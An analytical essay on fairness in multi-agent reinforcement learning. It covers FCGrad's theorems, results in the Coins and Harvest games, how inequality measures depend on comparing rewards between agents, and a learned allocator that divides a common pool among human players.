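According to the first theorem, an update with exact gradients and a small enough step never lowers the agent's own return or the group's average. It may still lower another agent's return. For example, a step that gives red 1 more and green 1 less is consistent with the theorem because the average is unchanged. Kim and Sycara infer that every agent's return improves because every agent uses the method, but green's own update may not make up for what it loses through red's. Training is therefore not guaranteed to be a series of Pareto improvements.

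Under the second theorem, the gap between each agent's return and the average shrinks to zero, making all returns equal. The main assumption is that conflicts keep recurring for as long as a gap remains. This is needed because FCGrad works to close the gap only during conflicts. At other times it follows the weighted average of the gradients, which can widen the gap. Kim and Sycara acknowledge that conflicts may stop recurring in practice, partly because the weights in this average affect how often conflicts arise.

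Recurring conflict is also not enough by itself. The proof assumes that the projected gradient never gets arbitrarily close to zero, but it is exactly zero when the two gradients point in opposite directions. Yu and colleagues prove that their method can stop at such a point, although they think noise in the gradient estimates makes this unlikely. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) describes the point where Yu and colleagues' method ends up, with two tasks, as Pareto-stationary. At such a point, no small change improves one objective without making another worse, but the objectives need not be equal.

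For example, suppose the agents in Coins are close to the outcome with the highest total, (15, 1). Green's gradients agree, because letting red have a coin would lower both green's return and the average, so green keeps collecting coins. Red's gradients conflict, because taking a green coin would raise its own return by 1 and lower the average by 1. If red can still change only the number of green coins it takes, its gradients are exactly opposed and its projected step is zero. The conflict recurs at every update, but the returns stay at about 15 and 1.

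The two theorems can both hold in this game only if the total never rises above 9 per 16 coins during training. Equal returns are impossible at a higher total, and under the first theorem a total that has passed 9 can't fall back to it. Untrained agents start with a low total, so their returns could become equal as it rises, but the first theorem doesn't ensure that the total stops rising at that point.

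### What the agents learned

Kim and Sycara ran each method four times. With two agents, the richer one's share of the total is 0.5 plus the Gini coefficient, so the coefficients translate directly into approximate shares:

| Training method | Gini coefficient | Richer agent's share |
|---|---|---|
| Group's total reward | 0.474 | 97% |
| Own reward only | 0.509 | 101% |
| Own reward with a penalty for inequality | 0.122 | 62% |
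| Fixed, equal weights on own return and average | 0.048 | 55% |
| Projection of both gradients | 0.039 | 54% |
| FCGrad | 0.010 | 51% |

A split of 15 to 1 has a Gini coefficient of 14/32, or 0.44. The agents trained on total reward had slightly less equal rewards, so they had not quite reached the highest total. Green may have taken some of the red coins (a fifth would be enough to explain the difference), or red may have missed some of its own.

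For the self-interested agents, the coefficient was above 0.5, which is possible with two agents only if at least one return is negative. At least one agent must therefore have finished below zero in at least one run. Jain's index, the study's other measure of equality, supports the same conclusion. It is the square of the total return, divided by the number of agents times the sum of their squared returns. With two agents, it can fall below 0.5 only if one return is negative, and it was 0.498.

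Green did worse than red in these runs, despite having 15 times as many coins of its own colour. Kim and Sycara suggest that frequent penalties held back green's learning, while red learned without them. But the rules put green at a disadvantage even if both agents are equally skilled. If they ignore colour and each pick up 8 of every 16 coins, red takes 7.5 green coins on average, and green takes half a red coin. Each agent loses 2 for every coin of its colour that the other takes, so green ends with −7 and red with 7. Green's return falls to zero if red takes just a third of the green coins.

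FCGrad gave the two agents almost identical returns, and the lower return was larger than the lower return under any of the six other methods. In Cleanup, FCGrad had reduced inequality without lowering the average return much. That isn't possible in Coins, because on the Pareto frontier a 51 to 49 split limits the total return to at most about 57% of its maximum.

Two simpler methods came close to the same split, and with four runs each, the differences between the three are hard to interpret. The fixed-weight result may depend on the weights chosen. Weighting an agent's own return and the two agents' average return equally amounts to a weight of 0.75 on its own return and 0.25 on the other's. When red takes a coin that green would otherwise have collected, red's weighted gain is 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 3 = 0. With slightly more weight on the average, red would do best to leave all such coins alone,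 and with slightly less, to take as many as it could. FCGrad uses the same weights when there is no conflict, so they may also partly explain its equal split. Repeating the Coins experiment with other weights would test this.

Kim and Sycara describe the fair outcome as one in which green gives up some of its coins, but the equal split more likely came about because red learned to take some green coins and never fully stopped. Giving a coin to red lowers both green's return and the average, so neither of green's gradients reinforces it.

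### Whether the price is worth paying

In Cleanup, the agents with low returns often do the work the others depend on, which gives them a claim to more. In Coins, the two agents can each collect only coins of their own colour, never harm each other, and still finish with returns of 15 and 1, entirely because of the colours of the coins.

One argument for reducing the gap is that green did nothing to earn its advantage. Another is that a little extra reward may matter more to an agent that has almost none. Both support moving from (15, 1) to (9, 3), which triples red's return and reduces the total by a quarter. The case for full equality is weaker, because equalizing the returns would halve green's, from 9 to 4.5, to give red 1.5 more.

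Lerer and Peysakhovich defined cooperation as maximising the sum of the returns, but defended this definition only for symmetric games like the ones they studied. They noted that people also care about how rewards are distributed. Their reasoning therefore leaves open what counts as cooperation when one agent has far better opportunities than another.

One argument against redistribution is that red can gain only by penalising green, which has done it no harm, and green loses three points for each point red gains. Guo and colleagues measure cooperation in Coins by counting the coins that agents collect in their own colour, so the equal outcome scores 12.5 out of 16 and the highest-total outcome scores 16. The score would be the same whether green agreed to give up the 3.5 coins or red stole them.

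Agents that disagree about what is fair can also end up worse off. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studies this in a different unequal coin game. Two agents can collect one type of coin only by stepping on it together, and it gives one of them more reward. Each coin of the other type is for one agent alone. Total reward is highest if they always collect the shared coins, but a rule that also gives weight to equality lets the disadvantaged agent sometimes take a coin for itself.

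Stastny and colleagues trained agents to maximise a chosen welfare function and to punish partners that defected. Some agents maximised the total reward, and others used a function that penalised inequality. When the two kinds met, agents sometimes mistook play aimed at reducing inequality for defection and punished it. These pairs did much worse than pairs that shared a welfare function. Agents that could switch between the two functions did better, but a partner that accepted only its own preferred function could exploit this flexibility.

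Equality also greatly reduces total reward in Coins because letting red take green's coins is a wasteful way to redistribute reward. If green could instead transfer reward to red without loss, it could give up 7 of its 15 points and leave both agents with 8, which Pareto-dominates 4.5 each. Even if half of every transfer were lost, both could have about 5.7. Swapping colours between episodes would also give each agent an average of 8, with no loss of total reward.

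The 44% loss therefore applies only when the roles are permanent and the agents cannot transfer reward to each other. Traffic control, which Kim and Sycara give as an example of mixed interests, may meet both conditions, because junctions can't swap places and drivers who save time at one junction can't give that time to drivers waiting at another.

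## Comparing rewards between agents that differ

The calculations for Coins counted one of red's points as equal to one of green's, but the agents' behaviour does not show that this is right. An agent that maximises its expected return acts the same way if the designer multiplies all its rewards by ten. The relative sizes of its own gains can be inferred from its choices, but not how those gains compare with another agent's. Adding up returns therefore requires the extra assumption that different agents' rewards can be measured on a common scale. Economists call this assumption interpersonal comparability.

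### What each measure assumes

Amartya Sen's 1970 book *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* helped to establish a simple test of the assumptions behind a rule for ranking outcomes. The test is to change the agents' numbers in some systematic way and see whether the ranking changes.

| Measure | Changes that leave the ranking alone | What the agents' returns must share |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto efficiency | Any increasing transformation, chosen separately for each agent | Nothing |
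| Total reward | One multiplier for everyone, plus a separate constant for each agent | A unit |
| Maximin | Any increasing transformation, the same for everyone | Levels |
| Nash welfare | A separate positive multiplier for each agent | Nothing, but each agent needs a meaningful zero |
| Generalised Gini function | One multiplier and one constant for everyone | A unit and levels |
| Gini coefficient | One multiplier for everyone | A unit and a zero |

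*Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Harsanyi, 2008) uses a spare concert ticket to explain the difference between comparing units of utility and comparing levels. To decide which friend should have the ticket, you need to know who would enjoy the concert most, not who is happiest to begin with. Total reward likewise requires comparing agents' gains and losses, while maximin requires comparing levels to identify the worst-off agent.

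In reinforcement learning, maximin requires a stronger assumption than total reward does. An agent that maximises its average return weighs gains against losses, so the sizes of the differences between its own returns are already meaningful. If we can also identify two different levels at which two such agents are equally well off, the difference between those levels must be the same size for both. This gives the agents a common unit, which makes their total reward meaningful too. Harsanyi gives this argument for people whose preferences over gambles reveal the size of their gains.

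Nash welfare is the product of the agents' returns, so doubling one agent's returns doubles it for every outcome and leaves their ranking unchanged. No other member of the α-fair family has this property. The sustainability metric depends only on when an agent's rewards are positive, not on how large they are.

For Pareto efficiency, the transformation has to apply to expected returns, because applying it to each episode's return before averaging can change an agent's preferences. For example, an agent that maximizes its average return prefers a guaranteed 5 to an even chance of 0 or 9, which averages 4.5. Squaring the returns first makes the guaranteed return worth 25 and the gamble worth 40.5 on average, so the agent prefers the gamble.

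### Rescaling red's rewards in Coins

In the game where 15 of every 16 coins are green, suppose the designer multiplies all of red's rewards by four, as if recording them in quarters instead of dollars. If red takes q of the green coins, green's return is still 15 − 3q, but red's is now 4 + 4q. The total is 19 + q, which rises with every coin red takes. Suppose instead that the designer adds 10 to red's return. The table gives the number of green coins that red takes under each rule:

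| Rule | Original rewards | Red's rewards × 4 | Red's return + 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| Highest Nash welfare | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Maximin | 3.5 | 1.6 | 1 |

The coins, the moves, each agent's preferences and the set of efficient outcomes are the same in all three versions. But multiplying red's rewards by four changes which outcome has the highest total, from red taking no green coins to red taking all of them. Under maximin, the same change leaves red with fewer coins, because red now appears better off.

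The multiplication can also reverse the equality metric's ranking. With the original rewards, letting red take 3.5 coins scores 1 and letting it take 2 scores 0.75. Afterward, they score 0.70 and 0.93 respectively.

The multiplier does not affect which outcome has the highest Nash welfare, but the choice of zero can change it greatly. Stastny and colleagues list a version for agents that bargain, which multiplies together each agent's gain over its disagreement value, the return it gets if bargaining fails. In Coins, failure might mean that both agents ignore colour and each collect half the coins, which gives green −7 and red 7. Measured from those returns, the product is highest when red takes 6.7 green coins, which gives green −5 and red 7.7. Measured from zero, it is highest when red takes 2, which gives green 9 and red 3. Rescaling cannot settle whether green's starting point should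 include the harm that red could do to it, which is a moral question.

### Harsanyi's theorem and equal weights

John Harsanyi's 1955 article *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* contains the best-known argument for adding. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states its theorem with three conditions:

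1. For each individual, the ranking of lotteries follows expected utility theory, meaning that it orders them by the average of some utility.
2. The overall ranking, which says what is better for the group, does too.
3. If a lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and it is strictly better overall if it is better for someone.

The overall ranking must then follow a weighted sum of the individual utilities, with fixed positive weights, because only such a sum satisfies both the second and third conditions. The second makes overall value an average over the possible outcomes, and the third makes it depend only on the individuals' expected utilities. Agents that maximise expected return meet the first condition by construction.

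The second condition is the easiest to reject. Suppose that returns of (10, 0) and (0, 10) to two agents are equally good overall. Expected utility theory then implies that tossing a coin between them is no better than either. Nash welfare, applied to expected returns, gives 0 to each outcome but 25 to the coin toss, because its expected returns are (5, 5). The economist Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that the coin toss is better because it gives both agents a chance, and anyone who agrees will reject the condition.

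Even if all three conditions hold, the theorem does not determine the weights. *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism* (Weymark, 1991) therefore describes Harsanyi's results as support for "weighted utilitarian" rules. Greaves defends Harsanyi against the objection that the utilities in the theorem may not measure well-being, but accepts the objection about weights. The overall ranking can be written as a plain sum only if each individual's scale is first chosen to include the weights. In Coins, a plain sum with red's rewards multiplied by four is the same rule as a weighted sum of the original rewards.

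d’Aspremont and Mongin (2008), in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi’s Aggregation Theorem*, do derive equal weights. They consider many possible sets of utility numbers instead of one and add an anonymity condition, under which swapping the numbers between individuals makes no difference. Anonymity would treat (15, 1) and (1, 15) as equally good. That is reasonable if a point means the same for red and green, but the condition applies just as well to the rescaled numbers, where it treats (15, 4) and (4, 15) as equally good. It requires equal weights on whatever numbers the designer supplies and does not say which numbers those should be.

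Harsanyi's other argument also leaves open how to compare rewards between agents. He imagined an impartial observer with an equal chance of being any member of the group. An observer who might be either red or green still has to decide how many of green's points equal one of red's.

Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, define a common unit of utility as a change in the world, described without reference to anyone's preferences, that raises every individual's utility by the same amount from any starting point. They prove that a planner who measures utilities in such a unit and accepts standard conditions, including anonymity, must rank outcomes by the sum of those utilities. They quote Kenneth Arrow, who doubted that such utilities existed: "I have no objection to adding them up if there's something to add."

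Coins has too many possible units for comparing the agents' rewards. One is a bundle of one red coin and one green coin, both otherwise uncollected, with each agent collecting the coin of its own color. This bundle raises each agent's return by 1, so it supports adding the returns without weights. A bundle of one red coin and four green coins is just as objective, but it raises red's return by 1 and green's by 4. If those count as equal gains, each of red's points is worth four of green's, and the weighted sum is highest when red collects every coin. In a constant-sum game, no common unit exists because no change benefits both agents.

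Caradonna and Raines accept that choosing among several units requires further economic or moral considerations. They also show that, for people choosing among lotteries over money prizes, several well-known rules, including Nash welfare, are sums in different units. The unit for Nash welfare is a percentage gain over the worst outcome. So Nash welfare doesn't require the agents' rewards to share a unit, but it still compares the agents, because it counts a 10% gain for red as equal to a 10% gain for green.

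### Agents that dislike unequal rewards

Some methods build a comparison of rewards into what each agent learns. Hughes and colleagues adapted a model of human fairness by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. In a group of N agents, agent i learns from its own reward rᵢ minus two penalties:

rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σⱼ≠ᵢ max(eⱼ − eᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σⱼ≠ᵢ max(eᵢ − eⱼ, 0)

Here eᵢ is a running total of agent i's rewards in which each reward counts less as it ages, and α is unrelated to the α in the α-fair family. The first penalty works like envy and applies when others are ahead, while the second works like guilt and applies when the agent itself is ahead. The best settings were α = 5 and β = 0.05, so being one point behind everyone lowers the agent's reward by 5 per step, and being one point ahead lowers it by 0.05. Both penalties subtract one agent's reward from another's, which assumes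 that the rewards share a unit and have comparable levels.

In Cleanup, guilt raised total reward. A guilt-prone agent that is ahead can reduce its penalty by cleaning the river, since that grows apples for the others. But most of the group had to be guilt-prone, because guilt-prone agents were easy to exploit. Envy did not help, since fining others does not make cleaning more attractive.

In Harvest, guilt helped only slightly, but one envious agent among five was enough to sustain the apples by fining agents that took more than it did. The group ate many more apples but lost a huge amount of reward to fines. Its total reward therefore depends on the size of the fine. Each hit takes 50 points from its target, which equals the loss of 50 apples only because the designers chose that number.

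The penalties worked partly by improving learning. The benefit disappeared when Hughes and colleagues delayed them, which suggests that an immediate penalty gives agents an early warning of damage that would otherwise show up much later.

Envy can also make agents destroy reward. In a small test game, two agents were in separate rooms, one with twice as many apples as the other. The poorer agent could press a button that removed all the apples the richer one had not yet eaten, but this gained the poorer agent no apples. Envious agents pressed the button, while agents trained only on their own reward never did.

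McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, used a different comparison based on social value orientation. Each agent calculates a reward angle, the arctangent of the others' average reward divided by its own, and receives a penalty for deviating from a target angle. An agent with a target of 0° is selfish, one with a target of 45° aims for equality, and one with a target of 90° aims for the others to receive all the reward.

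Multiplying everyone's rewards by the same number leaves the angle unchanged. Multiplying only the others' rewards by four changes a 45° angle to 76°, so the method, like the Gini coefficient, requires all agents' rewards to have a common unit and a common zero.

McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents with identical reward functions and drew five at a time to play Cleanup and a version of Harvest with separate apple patches:

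| Target angles in the population | Harvest: total reward | Harvest: equality | Cleanup: total reward | Cleanup: equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, averaging 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

The all-altruist population had the highest total reward in Harvest and by far the lowest equality. Every agent wanted the others to have the apples, but some agents still had to eat them, and a few specialised in doing so. McKee and colleagues concluded that total reward can hide this kind of inequality, and also reported the median return. In Cleanup, the mixed population had higher total reward and equality than the altruists.

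### When the same apple is worth more to some agents

Hughes and colleagues warned that the mix of inequity-averse agents would need to be set carefully in games with asymmetric outcomes. Alper Demir and colleagues tested agents in such games in *Fairness over Equality*. In one version of Harvest, five agents received 0.5 for each apple and the other five received 1.5. In a two-agent version of Coins, they scaled the penalties too, so the high-reward agent lost 3 when the other agent took its coin, while the low-reward agent lost 1.

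These changes only rescaled rewards. The agents had the same abilities, and an agent that maximised its own return exactly would have had no reason to act differently. Any new behaviour under the fairness methods came from comparing the rescaled rewards or from imperfect learning.

In this version of Coins, cooperation and exploitation give the same total reward. If each agent collects one coin of its own colour, the total is 1.5 + 0.5 = 2. If the high-reward agent takes both coins, it gets 3 and the other loses 1, so the total is again 2. If the gap between the two reward scales were any wider, exploitation would give the highest total. Demir and colleagues also reported the share of collected coins that matched the collecting agent's own colour, which distinguishes the two cases.

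In Harvest, ordinary self-interested agents depleted the apples, and the low-reward agents were the more aggressive. With inequity aversion, the low-reward agents stopped moving. The high-reward agents then collected all the remaining apples and scored high on sustainability. As in the 2017 Harvest experiments, fewer agents were harvesting, so the score resulted more from some agents being excluded than from agents holding back.

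This result is less surprising given the size of the penalty. With the study's settings, an agent's running total averages about nine times its reward per step. If all ten agents ate at the same rate, a low-reward agent's penalty for being behind the others would be at least 30 times what it earned from apples.

A perfect learner would have kept eating, since every apple narrows the gap. The low-reward agents probably stopped because their learning signal depended mostly on what other agents ate and very little on their own actions.

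With social value orientation and a target of 45°, the two groups of agents hit others equally often, but high-reward agents spent more time out of the game. Demir and colleagues infer that low-reward agents were targeting them, which would make sense because removing a high-reward agent lowers the others' average reward and brings the angle closer to 45°. The evidence is indirect, since high-reward agents hitting one another could produce the same figures. A count of who hit whom would show which explanation is right.

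Other experiments gave agents unequal abilities. In Harvest, five agents had a wider beam. Inequity aversion raised returns, peace and sustainability overall but widened the gaps between the wide-beam agents and the rest. In Coins, when one particular agent stole a coin, only coins of its own colour appeared for the next 25 steps. Its partner then collected most of them, so among self-interested agents the one with this ability earned less.

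### Measuring each agent within its own range

The remedy in *Fairness over Equality* is to compare how well each agent is doing by its own standards. Before calculating the penalties, each agent's running total e becomes

(e − e_min) / (e_max − e_min)

where e_min and e_max are the lowest and highest values that agent has reached so far. The result is 0 at the agent's worst and 1 at its best.

The paper illustrates this with a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the rewards are years in prison, written as negative numbers. The second prisoner has a previous conviction, which adds five years to every sentence he receives.

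| First prisoner | Second prisoner | Rewards before | Rewards after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | −1, −6 | 0.67, 0.67 |
| Cooperates | Defects | −3, −5 | 0, 1 |
| Defects | Cooperates | 0, −8 | 1, 0 |
| Defects | Defects | −2, −7 | 0.33, 0.33 |

Before normalisation, the prisoners' sentences differ by five years if both cooperate and by two if only the second defects. An envious second prisoner therefore has an extra reason to defect. Maximin also favours the second prisoner's defection over mutual cooperation, because the worst-off prisoner serves five years instead of six. After normalisation, mutual cooperation gives the prisoners equal scores and has the highest minimum score of any outcome.

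Mutual cooperation has the highest total reward both before and after normalising. Both reward ranges are three years wide, so normalising removes the five-year difference and divides everything by three. Neither step changes the ranking by total reward.

The adjustment is right for telling who is cooperating, because the second prisoner's extra five years do not depend on how it plays. But it doesn't show who is worse off, since it gives one year in prison and six years the same score of 0.67. Demir and colleagues mainly want to compare cooperation, so that agents are not penalised for gaps in reward that cooperation did not cause.

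In the games with rescaled apples and coins, normalising rewards largely restores the original symmetric game, and the adjusted methods did better. In Coins, agents with adjusted inequity aversion learned to collect only their own coins. In Harvest, low-reward agents went back to harvesting and the gap in time-outs disappeared.

It is hard to know how much of this came from normalising, because the study compared the unadjusted methods with versions that combined normalising with two other changes. The adjusted methods also restricted agents to local information and multiplied each agent's penalties by a weight chosen by hand. With inequity aversion in Coins, this weight was 12 for the high-reward agent and 4 for the low-reward one. Choosing these weights also involves a judgement about how much more responsibility the advantaged agent should bear.

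Range normalisation, used as a general way to compare returns between agents, assumes that going from the worst return to the best matters equally to every agent. This is plausible when agents face similar stakes, but if one agent stands to lose a few minutes and another a day's work, normalisation treats those losses as equal. Economists call adding up returns scaled this way relative utilitarianism, and Caradonna and Raines count it among the sums that differ only in their unit.

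The answer also depends on which outcomes define the range. In the unequal version of Coins, green's return can be anywhere from −30 to 16 and red's from −2 to 16. The two are equally far up their own ranges when red takes 6.7 green coins, which leaves green with −5.2 and red with 7.7. If both ranges instead run from 0 to 16, the equal outcome is 4.5 each.

Even an outcome that never happens can affect the result. When the returns are scaled to the full ranges and added, each of red's points has 46/18, or about 2.6, times the weight of one of green's. Red should take every coin only if this ratio is above 3, so it takes no green coins. Now suppose the map has a trap in which green could lose another 10 points, but green always avoids it. Green's range grows from 46 to 56, the ratio rises to about 3.1, and red must take every coin to maximise the normalised total.

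Demir and colleagues use the range of rewards each agent has actually experienced, so they do not need to know the possible extremes. But if others have always kept an agent away from the apples, its maximum is low, and a small harvest counts as its best possible performance. The comparison then does not show that the agent was excluded. The ranges settled early in the study's training runs, but a stable range could still reflect early exclusion.

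### Rewards that are comparable by stipulation

A designer might reply that none of this matters for artificial agents, because the designer wrote their reward functions and can declare that a point is worth the same for all of them.

Total reward is a good measure for many systems. Garrido-Merchán gives an example of three agents clearing a warehouse, where two can each move 10 pallets alone and the third can move 4. If the owner wants pallets moved and doesn't care which agent moves them, pallets are a common unit and the total is the right measure. But the owner then has no reason to want each agent to move the same number, so equality of returns doesn't matter. A designer who also reports a Gini coefficient is treating the returns as benefits and needs to specify who receives them.

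The reply fails when agents act for different people. Suppose two people each have a scheduling assistant whose reward function was learned from its owner's choices. The choices can show that one owner prefers a morning meeting to an afternoon one, and perhaps by how much compared with other options, but not whether that preference is stronger than the other owner's. If both reward functions run from 0 to 10, that is only a software convention and doesn't make the two owners' preferences comparable.

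Measuring rewards in the same physical unit does not by itself make them comparable between agents. Two navigation agents might both measure reward in minutes saved, but saving ten minutes matters far more to a driver about to miss a flight than to one with time to spare. Money has the same limitation. Caradonna and Raines give an example with three households in which adding up gains in money terms favours one tax reform and adding them up in a common utility unit favours another.

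Owners may also have a reason to misstate their rewards. In Coins, red's owner could secure every coin under the total-reward rule by multiplying red's reported rewards by four. Under maximin, the owner would do better to understate them, because halving them raises red's share from 3.5 green coins to 4.1. Under Nash welfare, multiplying red's rewards has no effect on the outcome, but subtracting a constant can help red by making it look closer to having nothing.

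Harsanyi thought that sceptics such as the economist Lionel Robbins had exaggerated the difficulty of comparing people's satisfaction. He argued that common psychological laws determine how much satisfaction a person with given characteristics gets from given resources. Our estimates of those laws are often wrong, especially across cultures, but that does not make the comparisons meaningless. Ng's *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* also defends such comparisons, drawing on Francis Edgeworth's idea of the smallest increase in happiness that a person can notice.

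If they are right, a designer could compare the owners of two assistants, but would need evidence about the owners themselves that the learned reward functions would not contain.

Another option is to divide control instead of reward. Under the rule in *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits*, each of N agents controls 1/N of the group's choices. When two agents prefer one option and a third prefers another, the group takes the majority's option two thirds of the time. Nash welfare gives the same split in the paper's example, but the rule only requires knowing each agent's favorite option.

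Avoiding comparison in this way can be wasteful. If red and green each decided who collects the coins in half the episodes, each would take every coin in its half. Green would average −7 and red 7. Both would do better if red took 6.7 of the green coins in every batch, which would give green −5 and red 7.7.

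## A resource allocator for human players that raised both surplus and equality

In Cleanup and the unequal version of Coins, training on total reward left some agents with little or nothing. By contrast, in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) trained an allocator to divide a common pool among four people to maximize the group's total earnings. It produced higher total earnings than the most productive simple rule and divided them more equally, although the training objective did not include equality.

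### The pool and the simple rules

The pool starts at its maximum of 200 units. In each round, the allocator offers part of it to each of the four players. Each player returns some of the offer and keeps the rest, which the study calls surplus. The returned units grow by 40% and go back into the pool, which cannot recover once it reaches zero. A game lasts 40 rounds, but the players do not know this in advance.

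If the allocator hands out the whole pool, the players must return 1/1.4, or 71%, of it to keep its size constant. When the pool is full, they can keep about 57 units per round between them. A single player can earn more in the short run by returning less.

The preprint, *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (2024), shows a round in which each player receives 50 units and the players return 14, 0, 0 and 28. These 42 units grow to 58.8. The study's three simple rules would divide them as follows:

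| Rule | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Player 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 14.7 | 14.7 | 14.7 | 14.7 |
| Proportional to the last return | 19.6 | 0 | 0 | 39.2 |
| Mixed (halfway between the two) | 17.15 | 7.35 | 7.35 | 26.95 |

A player who returns nothing in one round still gets a quarter of the next pool under the equal rule, but gets no further offers under the proportional rule and so has nothing to return in later rounds.

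### Training on simulated players

Reinforcement learning needs far more games than people can play. Koster and colleagues therefore recorded 537 games between people. They used these to train neural networks to imitate how much the players returned, given the offers, the previous returns and the size of the pool. They then trained the allocator on these virtual players to maximise total surplus over all players and all 40 rounds.

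The objective had no term for equality, but the allocator's network treated the players symmetrically. Its first offers were always equal, and it could not favour a player for being first on the list. It could still have given most of the pool to one player once the players' histories differed.

### The first comparison with people

The first experiment had 640 participants in 160 groups of four, with 40 groups under each rule:

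| Rule | Total surplus | Gini coefficient | Games that ended with all four players active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Lowest | About 0.1 | 5% |
| Mixed | Low | About 0.1 | 30% |
| Proportional | Highest of the simple rules | Just under 0.4 | None |
| Learned allocator | About 150% above proportional | Just over 0.2 | About 36% |

The equal and mixed rules had the lowest Gini coefficients mainly because the pool usually ran out and everyone earned little. The proportional rule kept the pool going to the end in 60% of games, almost as often as the learned allocator (65%), but in every one of those games at least one player had been excluded by the end.

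A group can have a Gini coefficient of 0.2 even when one player is badly off. In a group of four, for example, one player could have 5% of the surplus while the other three share the rest equally. But among the allocator's games that lasted all 40 rounds, those with a higher surplus tended to have a lower Gini coefficient (a correlation of −0.5). Under the proportional rule, a higher surplus was associated with more inequality (a correlation of 0.69).

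All the players start in the same position, so a higher group average means a randomly chosen player can expect to earn more. In that sense, the allocator was better for everyone before play began, but it may not have been better for every kind of player. Someone who always keeps the whole offer might prefer a rule without penalties.

The surplus score also differs slightly from what people were paid for. It gave all rounds equal weight, whereas their bonus depended on their earnings up to a randomly chosen round, so earnings from later rounds were less likely to count.

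### Why it paid to keep players active

The allocator made more equal offers when the pool was large. When the pool was small, it gave more to the players who returned the most. To check that pool size was the cause, Koster and colleagues gave the allocator false readings of the pool size in games with virtual players. When the reading was 90% too low, its offers were about as unequal as those of the proportional rule. Its offers became more equal when the reading was too high.

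The allocator also excluded players who returned little, but usually for only one to five rounds. It then made them a more generous offer, which gave them enough to start contributing again.

This policy suits a pool with a maximum size. When the pool is low, every returned unit helps it grow, so it makes sense to favour the players who return the most. When it is nearly full, returning too much is wasteful. For example, a lone player who receives all 200 units and returns 170 would bring the pool to 238, but 38 of those units are lost because the limit is 200. The player keeps only 30 units but could have kept 57 without shrinking the pool.

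Koster and colleagues found this pattern among the virtual players. Lone players returned more than the pool needed, while groups of four under the equal and mixed rules returned far too little. With the learned allocator, four active players returned close to the ideal 71%. In simulations of up to 1,000 rounds, the pool lasted an average of 271 rounds with the allocator, 105 with the proportional rule and 32 with the equal rule.

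### A simpler rule that players preferred

Koster and colleagues then wrote a rule that imitates the allocator. It divides a share w of the pool equally and the rest in proportion to the last returns, with w = (R/200)²², where R is the current size of the pool. The exponent of 22 gave the highest surplus with virtual players. It makes the rule almost purely proportional until the pool is nearly full:

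| Pool size | Share divided equally | Offer to a player who returned nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100% | 50 |
| 190 | 32% | 15.4 |
| 180 | 10% | 4.4 |
| 150 | 0.2% | 0.07 |

Players can return only whole units, so an excluded player cannot contribute again until the pool has recovered to about 170.

Three more experiments tested the rule and the allocator:

- The second had 40 groups each under the proportional rule, the new rule and the allocator. The new rule and the allocator both produced more surplus than the proportional rule, with no significant difference between them. The new rule had the lowest Gini coefficient of the three.
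- The third compared the new rule with a retrained allocator, using 80 groups for each. The allocator produced more surplus, but earnings were less equal.
- The fourth had 80 groups, each of which played three games in a row under either the retrained allocator or the proportional rule. The allocator produced more surplus in every game, and its surplus grew from the first game to the third, while surplus under the proportional rule fell. This happened even though the researchers had told players under the proportional rule that the pool would last if everyone kept 29%.

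The allocator is therefore better than the proportional rule on both total reward and equality, but compared with the simpler rule it is better on one and worse on the other. The same conflict appeared in a simulation in the preprint, where the researchers added a penalty for inequality to the allocator's objective. As they gradually raised the penalty's weight, both inequality and surplus fell.

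In the second and third experiments, players judged the simpler rule fairer and easier to understand, and were more willing to play under it again. Part of this preference may come from the instructions, which explained how the simpler rule worked but described only the allocator's goal.

*Deep mechanism design*, a review by Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025), describes an earlier allocator from the same research group that was trained directly to win players' votes. In the game, one player started each round with more money than the other three. The allocator rewarded players for the share of their money they contributed, and gave little back to those who contributed less than about half. It won more votes than the rules the researchers designed themselves. But the review notes that majority voting can override the legitimate interests of a minority.

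### When total reward protects each member

The pool game suggests a general condition. Suppose each member of a group needs some minimum reward to keep contributing, and the highest possible total would fall if any member stopped. A planner that maximises the total must then give every member at least their minimum.

For example, four people do a job that produces 40 units a day if they all work and 20 if only three do. Each needs 5 units a day to be able to work, and delivering a person's share costs 1 unit. Now suppose that a new tool lets three people produce as much as four:

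| | Total with all four | Total with one dropped |
|---|---|---|
| All four are needed | 40 − 4 = 36 | 20 − 3 = 17 |
| Three are enough | 40 − 4 = 36 | 40 − 3 = 37 |

Before the tool arrives, the total is highest when all four people are included. Afterwards, the total is one unit higher if one person is dropped and gets nothing. If delivery used no units, the totals in the second row would be equal, and a planner maximising the total would have no reason to prefer either option.

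Even when all four are needed, the condition guarantees only the minimum. Returns of (21, 5, 5, 5) and (9, 9, 9, 9) have the same total, so total reward favours equality only if equal shares themselves increase production, for example because people contribute more when they feel fairly treated.

The protection also lasts only while future contributions matter. In the last round of the pool game, returned units add nothing to the total, so an allocator that maximised the total exactly would offer the whole pool to the player likely to keep the most.

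Under the rules of the pool game, a single player who received all 200 units and returned exactly 71% would produce the same 57 units per round as a group of four. Including everyone raised the total because of how the virtual players behaved, and people behaved much like them. If one person learned to return exactly the right amount, the allocator could exclude the other three without lowering the total, much as agents in Harvest could be knocked out of the game with no loss of total reward.

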